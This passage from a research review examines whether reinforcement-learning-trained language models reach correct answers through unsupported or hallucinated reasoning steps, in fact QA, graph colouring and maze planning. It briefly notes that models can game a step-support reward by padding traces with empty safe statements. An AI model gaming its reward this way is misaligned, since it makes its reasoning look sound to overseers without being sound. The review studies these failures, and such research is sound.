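R1 belongs to the first group and beat V3 on both sets. Both findings about R1 may be correct, because recalling an obscure fact is a different task from resisting a misconception or choosing between two candidate answers. The studies' findings are more consistent for distilled models, which did worse on all three of Li and Ng's tests and on average in Yao and colleagues' results.

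The three recipes also differ in their training data and starting models, so the table can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and call for controlled training runs.

A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean more fabrication either, since a model that repeats itself without answering hasn't necessarily stated anything false. DeepMath-Zero, trained only with reinforcement learning, dropped from 54.5% to 34.4% on TriviaQA. In 14.7% of its wrong answers, the trace kept repeating the same flawed thought, sometimes until the model ran out of space. In another 4.3%, the answer didn't match the trace. The original model did neither. These failures could account for up to 12 of the 20 lost points, and probably fewer, since the model would have gotten some of those questions wrong anyway.

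Large-scale overwriting of stored knowledge probably didn't cause the drop, because training changed DeepMath-Zero's parameters very little. The average change was nearly 300 times smaller than in GLM-Z1-32B, whose accuracy rose. Yao and colleagues also report that models in the two weaker groups lost internal information about their own uncertainty. That evidence is hard to trust, because nine of the ten figures in the results table are identical to the TriviaQA accuracy scores, apparently by mistake.

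Both studies measure accuracy only by final answers. A model could write false steps and still reach correct answers, so these results can't show whether training makes the steps less accurate.

### Rewarding supported steps

If gains in accuracy depend on unsupported steps, training a model to avoid such steps should reduce the gains. Several teams have tried such training on questions that come with passages containing the facts. They count a step as supported only if the passages support it, so an unsupported step may still be true.

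Li and Ng's method, FSPO, uses a program to score each sentence of the trace as 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. It adds the average score to the reward for the answer. It also reverses the training signal for individual sentences. If a correct answer has an advantage of +1.5, a sentence in its trace that contradicts the evidence gets −1.5. A supported sentence in a trace with a negative advantage gets a positive signal.

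After this training, which also included 8,000 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's HaluEval score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% and its score on school arithmetic from 65.2% to 89.5%. Its steps were also more factual than those of a model trained with ordinary GRPO. Later tests by other teams gave mixed results. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) found that FSPO reduced wrong answers from 30.4% to 11.8% in a Llama model but increased them from 16.2% to 18.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

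Gui and colleagues developed their own method for questions that may or may not have an answer in the passages. Under an ordinary outcome reward, a model loses nothing by guessing on an answerable question, because a wrong guess and a refusal both earn 0. Their reward depends on how often the model was right (x) and wrong (y) before training. A correct answer earns y, a wrong one earns −x, and refusing an answerable question earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering pays better than refusing when

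py − (1 − p)x > 0, or p > x / (x + y).

On MuSiQue, the dataset used for training, Llama-3.1-8B was initially right on 54.1% of questions and wrong on 32.8%. Refusing counts as correct when a question has no answer. Given these rates, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above about 62%.

The second part of the method filters steps. When a trace has a positive advantage, training reinforces only its supported steps, and when the advantage is negative, training discourages only the unsupported ones. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training with this method, but didn't rise meaningfully with ordinary GRPO. The same judge model supplied the training signal and measured the improvement, so part of the rise may reflect the judge's biases. The judge also rejected true statements that the question didn't require.

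Averaged over all questions, Qwen was about as accurate with FaithRL (82.4%) as with GRPO (82.8%), but with FaithRL it gave about half as many wrong answers (7.3% versus 14.4%). These averages count correct refusals as correct answers. The next table shows averages over three test sets for only the questions that had an answer.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
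| None | 49.3% | 18.7% | 32.0% |
| GRPO | 78.2% | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| GRPO with step filter | 71.3% | 8.4% | 20.4% |
| GRPO with new outcome reward | 68.6% | 8.8% | 22.5% |
| FaithRL (both changes) | 70.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

After GRPO training, the model's refusals fell by 26 points and its wrong answers fell slightly, so it was answering many more questions correctly. The training rewarded the model for refusing unanswerable questions, which may have limited guessing.

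FaithRL kept about 21 of the 29 points of accuracy that GRPO gained, or about 74%. For Llama, it kept about 87%. The lower accuracy came from extra refusals, and FaithRL gave fewer wrong answers than GRPO. The step filter lowered accuracy by 7 points when added to ordinary GRPO, but raised it by 2 when used with the new outcome reward. Most of GRPO's gain evidently doesn't require a high share of unsupported steps, though some of it may.

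Support is also a weaker standard than sound reasoning. In one of Gui and colleagues' examples, the models had to identify which song on a Coolio greatest-hits album samples Stevie Wonder. According to the passage, the album's songs come from earlier albums, including one called *Gangsta's Paradise*. The FaithRL model mistook this album for the song of the same name and gave the correct answer, "Gangsta's Paradise". The GRPO model replied that it didn't know. Gui and colleagues call the FaithRL model's reasoning logically sound, but the passage doesn't state that the song is on the greatest-hits album.

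*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a separate method, also called FaithRL, for small models, whose traces often contain unsupported sentences. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gave a supported answer 67.4% of the time, but only 6.0% of its traces had every sentence supported. Such a strict standard is hard to meet in a long trace. When Nie and colleagues checked only the sentences that most affected the model's confidence in its answer, the figure rose to 39.1%.

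One method cuts a reasoning trace at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new continuation from there. If the original trace earns a reward of R and the new one earns R′, the shared opening receives the average, (R + R′)/2. Relative to that average, the old continuation gets (R − R′)/2 and the new one gets (R′ − R)/2. Training can therefore favour the better continuation without penalizing the sound steps before it. Correct answers also earn rewards for their supported sentences. Models can exploit this by padding traces with safe statements that add nothing, so the method penalizes repetition.

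On NewsQA, accuracy rose while unsupported sentences became less common. Accuracy here is the average word overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Unsupported sentences before right answers | Unsupported sentences before wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B, before | 34.1 | 21.0% | 40.6% |
| After | 46.4 | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 53.5 | 8.3% | 19.7% |
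| After | 58.3 | 5.4% | 11.5% |

These gains did not require more unsupported steps. The measurement is also more independent than Gui and colleagues', because one model scored sentences during training and a different model judged them afterwards. Pham and colleagues' smallest model had shown a similar pattern.

Nie and colleagues also report that ordinary GRPO made the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers better supported but its traces worse. People sometimes fear this effect from outcome rewards. However, accuracy on NewsQA fell from 34.1 to 28.6, so this isn't an example of unsupported steps producing a gain.

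A false step can still matter when the answer is right. Nie and colleagues took traces with correct answers and unsupported sentences, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions designed to trigger the same misunderstandings. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed 59.5% of them, and Qwen3-1.7B failed 48.8%. These rates overstate the danger, because the team kept only the question that the model got wrong most often out of five for each case. A fairer test would also include equally tricky questions based on supported sentences, to show how much of the failure comes from the original mistake.

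## Graph colouring with edges that are not in the problem

Checking a statement about Helen Keller or the Brazilian currency depends on a database that may be incomplete. Graph colouring avoids this problem because the prompt lists every relevant fact, so if a model relies on an unlisted edge, it has made that edge up. Graph colouring has therefore produced some of the clearest evidence of hallucinated steps, although in the best-documented cases those steps led to wrong answers.

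The task is to give each vertex (node) one of a fixed number of colours so that no two vertices joined by an edge have the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring is easy, but with three or more colours, no known method finds a valid one quickly for every large graph.

Suppose a graph has five vertices, numbered 3 to 7, with an edge between every pair except 6 and 7, and four colours are available. Vertices 3, 4 and 5 are all joined to each other, so they need three different colours, say red, green and blue. Vertices 6 and 7 are each joined to all three, so both have to be yellow, which is allowed because no edge joins them. If a model invents the edge (6, 7), all five vertices would need different colours, so it will reason validly from that false step to the wrong conclusion that four colours aren't enough.

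### GPT-4's imaginary conflicts

Researchers found early on that GPT-4 invented edges when asked to check colourings. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) gave it 100 graphs, each with 10 to 17 vertices, and it coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt. They then had it criticise its own answers and try again, up to 15 times, after which only one graph had a correct colouring.

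GPT-4 had produced a correct colouring for 40 of the graphs at some point, but as a critic it never identified one as correct. In 39 of these cases, it wrongly claimed that pairs of vertices were joined and had the same colour. In one printed exchange, it claimed that vertices 0 and 3 shared an edge, but the prompt listed edges from vertex 0 only to 7, 8, 9 and 11.

GPT-4 invented edges most often when the colouring had no real conflicts. It cited a nonexistent edge in 72 of 100 correct colourings, compared with 26 of 100 random colourings, which had about seven real conflicts each. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), the fuller version of the study, reports that GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. When told that a correctly coloured pair of vertices was in conflict, it also recoloured the pair 94% of the time,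 the same rate as for a real conflict.

GPT-4 is now a very old model, and the prompts discouraged it from writing out its reasoning. Later models can go through the edges one by one in a long trace, so we might expect them to stop making this mistake.

### Eight vertices, four colours

Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, tested six models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta, and DeepSeek-R1. They ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Grok at low and high.

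The main problem set comes from Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier paper, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025). The set has 500 random eight-vertex graphs, each with 14 to 23 of the 28 possible edges. Four colours are enough for 306 of them but not for the other 194. The model has to give a valid colouring or write "Impossible".

Each problem comes in two wordings. The mathematical wording numbers the vertices from 0 to 7 and lists the edges as pairs. The "friends" wording describes eight people, from Alice to Heather, who are going to a party and don't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends. Each model answered every problem five times in each wording, for 2,500 answers per wording.

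A single invented edge can make the printed example problem impossible to solve. The graph has 21 edges, and vertices 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7 are all joined to each other except for 5 and 7. Only 72 of the 65,536 possible colourings are valid, and all 72 give vertices 5 and 7 the same colour, so a model that invented the edge (5, 7) would rule out every one of them.

A model can fail in three ways. It can call a colourable graph impossible, give an invalid colouring for a colourable graph, or give a colouring for a graph that has none. Nearly every model mostly made the first mistake. Claude was wrong on more than 10% of the colourable problems in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors at all in the mathematical wording, and only two and five in the friends wording. (Grok's five errors were two replies repeated word for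 word, so they say little about which mistake it tends to make.)

The models could clearly follow the task instructions. On graphs with four vertices and two colours, their error rates were at most 1–2%, and most of the newer ones made no mistakes.

### Would the answer be right if the edge existed?

Heyman and Zylberberg noticed that DeepSeek-R1's traces sometimes mentioned edges that weren't in the prompt. To see how many errors this could explain, they used a program to pick out claims about edges in the text, then checked the apparent hallucinations by hand. When a model had called a colourable graph impossible to colour, they added the model's false edges to the graph. If that made the graph uncolourable, the false edges could explain the wrong answer.

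The results varied greatly. The table shows the two highest reported shares and the lowest. Each row covers 1,530 answers to colourable problems.

| Model and wording | Wrongly "Impossible" | Would be right with the false edges | Share of these errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematical | 39 | 33 | 85% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friends | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1.0% |
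| Grok 3 Mini at low effort, mathematical | 143 | 17 | 12% | 1.1% |

Grok looks less unusual in the last column, because invented edges could explain wrong answers about as often for Grok as for Gemini. Grok made many more errors of other kinds, and at low effort it may often have stopped looking for a colouring and declared the problem impossible.

The true numbers may be higher, because the search could miss false edges. The reasoning traces of o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini are also hidden. For Gemini, and for o3-mini at high effort, Heyman and Zylberberg had to rely on the explanation given with the final answer, which the model may have written after reaching that answer. o1-mini, and o3-mini at its other effort settings, gave too little explanation to check.

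The test can also wrongly identify an edge as the cause of an error. In a dense graph, many of the absent edges would make colouring impossible if they existed, so a model could mention one and fail for another reason. It would be useful to compare these edges with the false edges in traces that led to correct answers on colourable problems. If the edges in those traces would rarely have made the graph uncolourable, the evidence that false edges caused the wrong answers would be much stronger. The paper doesn't report this comparison, but it includes an experiment that doesn't rely on traces.

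### Graphs built to expose the mistake

The models invented some edges more often than others. In the mathematical wording, the most common invented edge was usually (6, 7), followed by (5, 6) and, less often, (5, 7). In the friends wording, it was the friendship between George and Heather, the last two people on the list. The graphs were random, so the absent edges had no such pattern.

If models tend to invent the edge (6, 7), they should do especially badly on graphs where that edge would change the answer. To test this, Heyman and Zylberberg built two new sets of 400 colourable graphs, each with 100 graphs for every edge count from 20 to 23. The first set was random apart from being colourable. In the second, "adversarial" set, the edge (6, 7) was always absent, and adding it would always make the graph uncolourable.

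For almost every model and wording, errors rose from the original colourable problems to the new random set, and again on the adversarial set. The pattern was less clear for models that made few errors. This result doesn't depend on reading traces, so it also covers o1-mini. For Claude and for Grok at low effort, the "would be right" share was low on the original problems but much higher on the new ones.

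The first rise is hard to interpret, because the new graphs also had more edges on average, and denser colourable graphs are harder for these models anyway. The second is better evidence, since both new sets have the same numbers of edges, but the sets still differ in one respect. If adding (6, 7) makes a graph uncolourable, every valid colouring gives 6 and 7 the same colour. A graph with many such pairs is more likely to be in the adversarial set, and it may also be harder to colour. Renumbering the same graphs so that the crucial missing edge becomes (0, 1) would control for this. The graphs would be as hard as before, so any drop in errors would come from the models' bias towards hallucinating (6, 7).

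Heyman and Zylberberg also tested o3-mini and Grok, at high effort, on larger problems with 12 vertices and six colours. Half of the 500 graphs were colourable. Error rates rose, but only to a few percent at most, and most errors again consisted of calling a colourable graph impossible. Most of these answers would have been right if the false edges had been in the graph, except for Grok in the mathematical wording, where this was true of 9 of 24. The most common invented edge was now (10, 11), or Kathy and Larry. It changed with the size of the graph, so the models seem most likely to invent an edge between the last two vertices, whatever their numbers or names.

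To explain the pattern in the last two vertices, Heyman and Zylberberg suggest that models may confuse vertices late in the order with each other, and may not distinguish what the prompt states from what they have written themselves. The layout of the prompt could also matter. The printed example lists edges in order of their lower-numbered vertex, so all of vertex 0's edges appear together, while vertex 7's are scattered through the list. Shuffling the list would show whether this contributes.

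The study covers only one kind of problem, but similar errors occur elsewhere. In a task that involves choosing operations to meet a series of checkpoints, *Reasoning* (2025) attributes 18% of DeepSeek-R1's failures to invented conflicts between constraints. In one case, R1 declared a problem unsatisfiable, claiming that two checkpoints contradicted each other, although a solution could meet both.

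### An explanation the researchers withdrew

In their earlier paper, Heyman and Zylberberg had concluded that the models' main weakness was searching through alternatives. They measured how often a simple program could colour each graph by going from vertex to vertex without changing an earlier choice. When this works less than half the time, a solver usually has to back up and try other possibilities. On such graphs, o1-mini's error rate was about 16%, up from about 4.5% on graphs of middling difficulty, and R1's was about 10.5%, up from about 3%.

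But the graphs that the simple program failed on also tended to have more edges. In an appendix to the later paper, Heyman and Zylberberg tested the same two models on 711 new colourable graphs, all with 19 or 20 edges, and compared only graphs with the same number of edges. The pattern reversed, with both models making fewer errors on the graphs that were harder for the simple program. Heyman and Zylberberg withdrew their explanation and say they don't know why this happens.

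Invented edges might be the reason. If a graph's vertices fall into four groups, with no edges inside a group and nearly every possible edge between groups, the simple program will usually colour it, using one colour per group. But a single invented edge inside a group can easily make the graph impossible to colour with four colours. Counting the absent edges that would have this effect in each of the 711 graphs would test the idea, and the graphs and responses are public.

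### Forgotten edges

Heyman and Zylberberg didn't look for edges that the models had overlooked, because omissions are much harder to spot in a trace. They argue that the models probably forget edges less often than they invent them. A forgotten edge removes a constraint, so it should lead to invalid colourings, which the models seldom produced.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because omitted edges are easier to catch than invented ones. A model that omits an edge ends up with a colouring it can check against the list before answering, while a model that invents an edge ends up with "Impossible" and has no colouring to check. Omissions could therefore be common in the traces but rarely show in the answers.

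Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, counted both kinds of mistake in a different task, finding a route between two nodes when one always existed. They read R1's traces for very large graphs, where identifying the right first move would take at least 300 rounds of searching. A trace could contain several mistakes.

| Fault in the trace | Said there was no route | Gave a wrong route |
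|---|---|---|
| Overlooked an edge partway | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overlooked a branch at the start | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invented an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

R1 often missed edges, at least in graphs of this size. One trace included the needed edge, (860, 227), followed by a statement that the edge wasn't listed.

Invented edges also have opposite effects in route-finding and graph colouring. When a model is looking for a route, an extra edge gives it another way through, so inventing an edge tends to produce a false "yes" and forgetting one tends to produce a false "no". In colouring, an extra edge adds a restriction, so inventing one tends to produce a false "no". A change in the number of false "no" answers therefore can't show whether a model is hallucinating more unless one knows what an edge does in the task.

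### When a false edge leaves the answer right

An invented edge doesn't always cost accuracy, even in graph colouring. If the model otherwise reasons correctly, there are three possibilities:

| Real graph | With the false edge | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colourable | Still colourable | Right, because its colouring obeys every real edge too |
| Colourable | Uncolourable | Wrong: "Impossible" |
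| Uncolourable | Uncolourable | Right: "Impossible" |

Adding an edge can never make an uncolourable graph colourable, so the last row has no exceptions. On such a graph, a model can invent an edge, build its whole argument on it and still get full marks. The answer would be correct but unsupported, and the reasoning would contain a real hallucinated step, which the failed probes in Zhang and colleagues' study never established. Penalising every invented edge, as their graph training did, would catch all three cases, while rewarding only the answer would catch just the middle one.

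The mix of problems therefore decides how hallucination affects the score. Suppose that invented edges cause a model to answer "Impossible" on an extra 10% of the colourable graphs, which it used to colour correctly, and on an extra 10% of the uncolourable ones, for which it used to give invalid colourings. If c is the share of colourable graphs, then

change in accuracy = −10c + 10(1 − c) = 10(1 − 2c) points.

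On the eight-vertex set, where the colourable fraction c is 0.612, accuracy falls by about 2.2 points. On the 12-vertex set, where half the graphs are colourable, it doesn't change. If only a fifth of the graphs were colourable, accuracy would rise by 6 points, and someone who looked only at the score would think the model had improved.

The models in the study had little to gain in this way, because they already got most of the uncolourable problems right, and R1 made almost no errors on them. The visible effect of the invented edges was mostly to lower the models' accuracy.

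The hidden effect is harder to measure. Every model with a visible trace gave many answers that contained a false edge but not the usual error. Some of the graphs were uncolourable anyway, some were still colourable with the extra edge, and sometimes the model corrected its mistake. Heyman and Zylberberg don't say how often each happened, so readers can't split their published figures into supported and unsupported correct answers.

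Their saved responses could probably settle it for the uncolourable graphs. At least 193 of the 194 contain five vertices that are all joined to each other, which proves that four colours aren't enough. A model will often justify "Impossible" by naming such a group, and a program could check whether all ten edges in the named group exist. If any edge is missing, the stated proof fails even though the answer is right; otherwise, a false edge elsewhere in the trace was harmless.

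For colourable graphs, the answer itself needs less checking, because a valid colouring meets every real constraint regardless of how the model found it. A lucky guess is also very unlikely. In the printed example, a random colouring would be valid about once in 900 attempts. However, a model that always answered "Impossible" would score 38.8% on the eight-vertex set.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models have so far measured whether their answers are correct, not whether they invent edges. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 problems of 39 types, including graph colouring. A model must either produce a solution, which a program checks, or report that none exists. Always reporting that none exists would score 30.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 without extended reasoning scored 18.5%, while GPT-5.5 scored 66.9%. The scores are low partly because the set includes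 only problems that at least one leading model had failed.

Sonnet mostly made the opposite error to the earlier reasoning models. It was right about whether a solution existed in 72.0% of cases, but it usually couldn't produce a valid one, and it recognised only 16.8% of the impossible problems. Other models sometimes failed to find a solution and then said none existed. That error has the same effect on the score as one caused by an invented constraint, so a wrong "Impossible" isn't by itself evidence of hallucination. Access to a programming tool raised Sonnet's score to 70.5%. A solver program won't add edges to the problem it is given, but the model can still add one when entering the problem.

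Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on graph colouring at increasing levels of difficulty in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate through the middle levels. Their program checked the final colouring for broken constraints, so it couldn't detect when a model had given up because of an edge that wasn't in the problem.

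Some evidence suggests that newer models keep better track of a graph. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a logic problem that encoded a graph-colouring problem. Gemini 3.1 worked out that each group of three variables stood for one vertex and its three possible colours, then recovered the constraints and reasoned about the graph. This is a single example, but a model that often misread which vertices were joined would find this hard to do.

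The adversarial graphs would be good for retesting current models, because the method doesn't require seeing a trace. The graphs would have to be much larger, since o3-mini was already close to perfect on eight vertices. If models made more errors when the missing edge joined the last two vertices than on renumbered copies of the same graphs, that would show they still have the old habit.

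## Maze planning: better plans from less valid search records

In graph colouring, a program can check every claim about an edge, but it first has to find those claims in ordinary English, and Heyman and Zylberberg's program could miss some. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small models to solve mazes and write their traces in a fixed format that a program can replay line by line. After reinforcement learning, one model solved far more mazes even though its traces had become much less valid, and the entire gain came from correct answers that the traces did not support. Another model improved after the same kind of training without its traces becoming less valid.

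### How a search becomes a trace

Each problem is a 30 × 30 grid of free cells and walls, with a start and a goal. The model has to write a plan, a series of moves up, down, left or right that leads from the start to the goal without entering a wall. Any such plan counts as correct, even if it isn't the shortest.

The training traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it finds, A* adds two numbers: g, the number of moves from the start, and h, the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It keeps an "open list" of cells it has found but not yet explored. At each step it moves the cell with the lowest total from the open list to a "closed list" and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. Once it moves the goal to the closed list, it reads off the route.

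One example is a 3 × 3 grid with the start at (0,0) in the bottom left corner, the goal at (2,0) in the bottom right, and a wall between them at (1,0).

| A* closes | A* adds to the open list (g + h) |
|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,1): 1 + 3 = 4 |
| (0,1) | (0,2): 2 + 4 = 6, and (1,1): 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (1,1) | (1,2): 3 + 3 = 6, and (2,1): 3 + 1 = 4 |
| (2,1) | (2,2): 4 + 2 = 6, and (2,0): 4 + 0 = 4 |
| (2,0) | The search ends |

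The plan is up, right, right, down. In the trace, "create 0 1 c1 c3" puts (0,1) on the open list with g = 1 and h = 3, and "close 0 1 c1 c3" moves it to the closed list.

The validator carries out these operations on its own copies of the lists. It rejects a trace if:

- a line is malformed;
- the trace uses a wall, such as (1,0);
- it creates a cell that isn't next to the one it last closed;
- it closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or closes one twice;
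- it never closes the goal;
- the plan differs from the route that the trace found.

A step that uses a wall or a false neighbour contradicts the maze, so it is hallucinated. Closing a cell that isn't on the open list breaks A*'s bookkeeping rules, but the cell may still be free and reachable. A trace can pass the validator even if it doesn't always choose the cell with the lowest total.

### Two models and two kinds of maze

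Valmeekam and colleagues took the design of a small Qwen model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), and trained models with about 380 million parameters from random weights. They trained each model only on mazes, using 500,000 examples with correct traces and plans.

The first model trained on mazes from Wilson's algorithm, which have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two cells. The second trained on "Searchformer-style" mazes, named after an earlier maze-solving model. These have walls on a random 30% to 50% of the cells and can contain loops. The tests used 1,000 new mazes of each kind and of three others: mazes from Kruskal's algorithm and from depth-first search (DFS), which have no loops, and "Drunkard's Walk" mazes, which look more like caves.

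At this stage, the Wilson model solved 79.9% of the Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those correct plans had a valid trace. The Searchformer-style model solved 56.2% of the Searchformer-style mazes, and 81.1% of those plans had a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues describe a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct plans and valid traces, but their figures imply a strong correlation here. Across all five test sets, the Wilson model found a correct plan in only about 3% of cases without a valid trace, and the Searchformer-style model in about 10%. That doesn't prove that the plans depended on the traces. Some mazes may have been too hard for a model to produce either a valid trace or a correct plan, and a model that runs out of space partway through its trace never writes a plan.

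### One slip in hundreds of lines

Another model was trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It was then tested on mazes that required shorter and longer searches. Here S is the number of correct plans with a valid trace, and U is the number of correct plans with an invalid trace.

| Length of A* trace (tokens) | Accuracy | Valid among correct plans | S | U |
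|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 72.8% | 93.2% | 67.9 | 5.0 |
| 1,000–3,500 | 67.8% | 87.9% | 59.6 | 8.2 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% | 21.6 | 13.4 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% | 8.4 | 7.8 |

A single error invalidates the whole trace, so length alone explains some of this fall. At five tokens per line, a typical trace of 2,250 tokens has 450 lines. For 87.9% of such traces to be valid, the model must get about 99.97% of lines right. At that rate, about 81% of the traces in the third row and 78% in the fourth would still be valid. The actual figures are much lower, so the model also made more errors per line on searches longer than those it had trained on.

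Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of A* without its mechanism. The model does worse on longer searches, which supports this, since someone who knew the algorithm could keep applying it. But imitating the style wouldn't be enough to produce hundreds of consecutive correct operations on a new maze.

### The same training, opposite results

Each model then underwent GRPO training on 10,000 new mazes of the same kind it had been trained on before. The table shows results at the start, halfway checkpoint and end of this training.

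| Model and test mazes | Stage | Accuracy | Valid among correct plans | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searchformer-style model, Wilson mazes | Start | 40.8% | 89.0% | 36.3 | 4.5 |
| | Halfway | 54.2% | 72.0% | 39.0 | 15.2 |
| | End | 63.7% | 52.1% | 33.2 | 30.5 |
| Searchformer-style model, own kind | Start | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6 | 10.6 |
| | Halfway | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8 | 28.6 |
| | End | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7 | 50.4 |
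| Wilson model, Wilson mazes | Start | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6 | 2.3 |
| | Halfway | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87.0 | 1.9 |
| | End | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0 | 1.6 |

On Wilson mazes, the Searchformer-style model's accuracy rose by 22.9 points, as S fell by 3.1 and U rose by 26.0. The Wilson model's accuracy rose by 9.7 points, all in S.

This split depends on which traces the validity figures cover. The Searchformer-style results are captioned only "Trace Validity", which could cover all traces but probably covers only those with correct plans. The starting values are identical to ones that the paper reports elsewhere for correct plans only. A separate count of errors in all 5,000 responses also gives nearly the number of valid traces we would expect if the figures cover only correct plans.

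According to the paper's abstract, accuracy rose without "any improvements in trace validity", but on DFS mazes the Wilson model's trace validity among correct plans rose from 87.4% to 92.9%.

Learning to solve more mazes does not alone explain why the Searchformer-style model lost validity. On its own kind of maze, S rose by about 8 points in the first half of training and then fell by 15 in the second, while accuracy rose only another 7. Across the five test sets, the share of its failed traces that came with a correct plan also rose from 10% to 53%, while the Wilson model's share stayed at about 3%.

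### Skipped lines or imaginary passages?

We can check whether the Searchformer-style model was inventing passages through walls by looking at the first error in each of its traces. The figures are percentages of all responses, including those with wrong plans.

| First error | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed line | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.7 |
| Closed a cell not on the open list | 18.0 | 20.9 | 40.2 |
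| Plan differed from the trace | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Used a wall | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Other | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| None | 39.7 | 41.8 | 32.8 |

Wall errors became less common as the first error, and by the end they accounted for at most about 4% of the unsupported correct plans. Most of the growth came from closing cells that weren't on the open list.

That error can have different causes. The model may have left out a "create" line for a free cell next to the area it had explored, which is like skipping an obvious step in a proof. Or it may have jumped to a part of the maze that the search hadn't reached. The count also stops at the first error, so it excludes any hallucinated passages later in the trace.

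As a repair test, the validator could check whether each unlisted cell that a trace closes is free and next to a closed one. If so, it would add the missing line and continue. If most traces then passed, GRPO would mainly have taught the model to abbreviate.

We also can't infer from the drop in validity how bad a typical trace became. If traces have 450 lines and errors are independent, a rise in the error rate from about one line in 3,900 to one in 690 is enough to lower validity from 89% to 52%. A few nonsensical passages would lower the score as much as isolated slips.

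### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether the traces had to be about the right maze. They trained new models on the same mazes and correct plans, but took each trace from a different maze. These "swapped" traces look like real A* records, but they start in the wrong place and often go through walls. They also trained a model only on plans. The table shows plan accuracy.

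| Training mazes and traces | Wilson | Kruskal | DFS | Drunkard | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no traces | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Searchformer-style, correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Searchformer-style, swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

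None of the swapped models' traces were valid, yet these models did better than those with correct traces in nine of ten comparisons. The differences among the Wilson-trained models are mostly small, but the last two in the bottom row are very large, and similar gaps appeared when the team retrained the models from other random weights.

These traces contain hallucinated steps. In about a third of them, the first error is a wall marked as free space. A search of one maze gives no usable route through another, so the false steps can't have led to the correct plan, and the network must find the route in some other way.

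The traces still help, since accuracy on Wilson mazes is 83.3% with swapped traces and 10.0% with none. Writing them may give the network more computation before it produces a plan, as the filler numbers seem to have done in Greenblatt's test. They may also teach general facts during training, because even a trace from the wrong maze shows which coordinates are adjacent. Training a model with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

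The swapped models' advantage may come partly from correct traces being harder to write. The first error was a malformed line in 31.1% of the Searchformer-style model's responses with correct traces, compared with 4.5% with swapped traces. A model that relies on an exact trace can fail when the trace breaks down, while one that has learned to ignore the trace's content can continue.

Among the Wilson-trained models, GRPO helped the one trained on swapped traces more. Its score rose from 83.3% to 99.5% on Wilson mazes and from 52.6% to 81.9% on DFS mazes, though it still produced no valid traces. Among the Searchformer-style models, the one trained on correct traces gained far more on the kind of maze it was trained on, but it started much lower and still finished at 89.1%, compared with 98.5% for the swapped model.

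### Mixing correct and swapped traces

In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, the team varied how many of the traces were swapped. Accuracy was high when all the traces were correct, fell when some were swapped, and recovered when all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness. This is plausible, since a model trained on a mixture cannot predict which kind of trace comes next.

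What GRPO then did to the mixed models may explain why it had opposite effects on the two original ones.

| Share of traces swapped | Accuracy before | S | U | Accuracy after | S | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% | 54.9 | 9.8 | 82.5% | 75.8 | 6.7 |
| Half | 61.8% | 50.2 | 11.6 | 87.9% | 64.7 | 23.2 |
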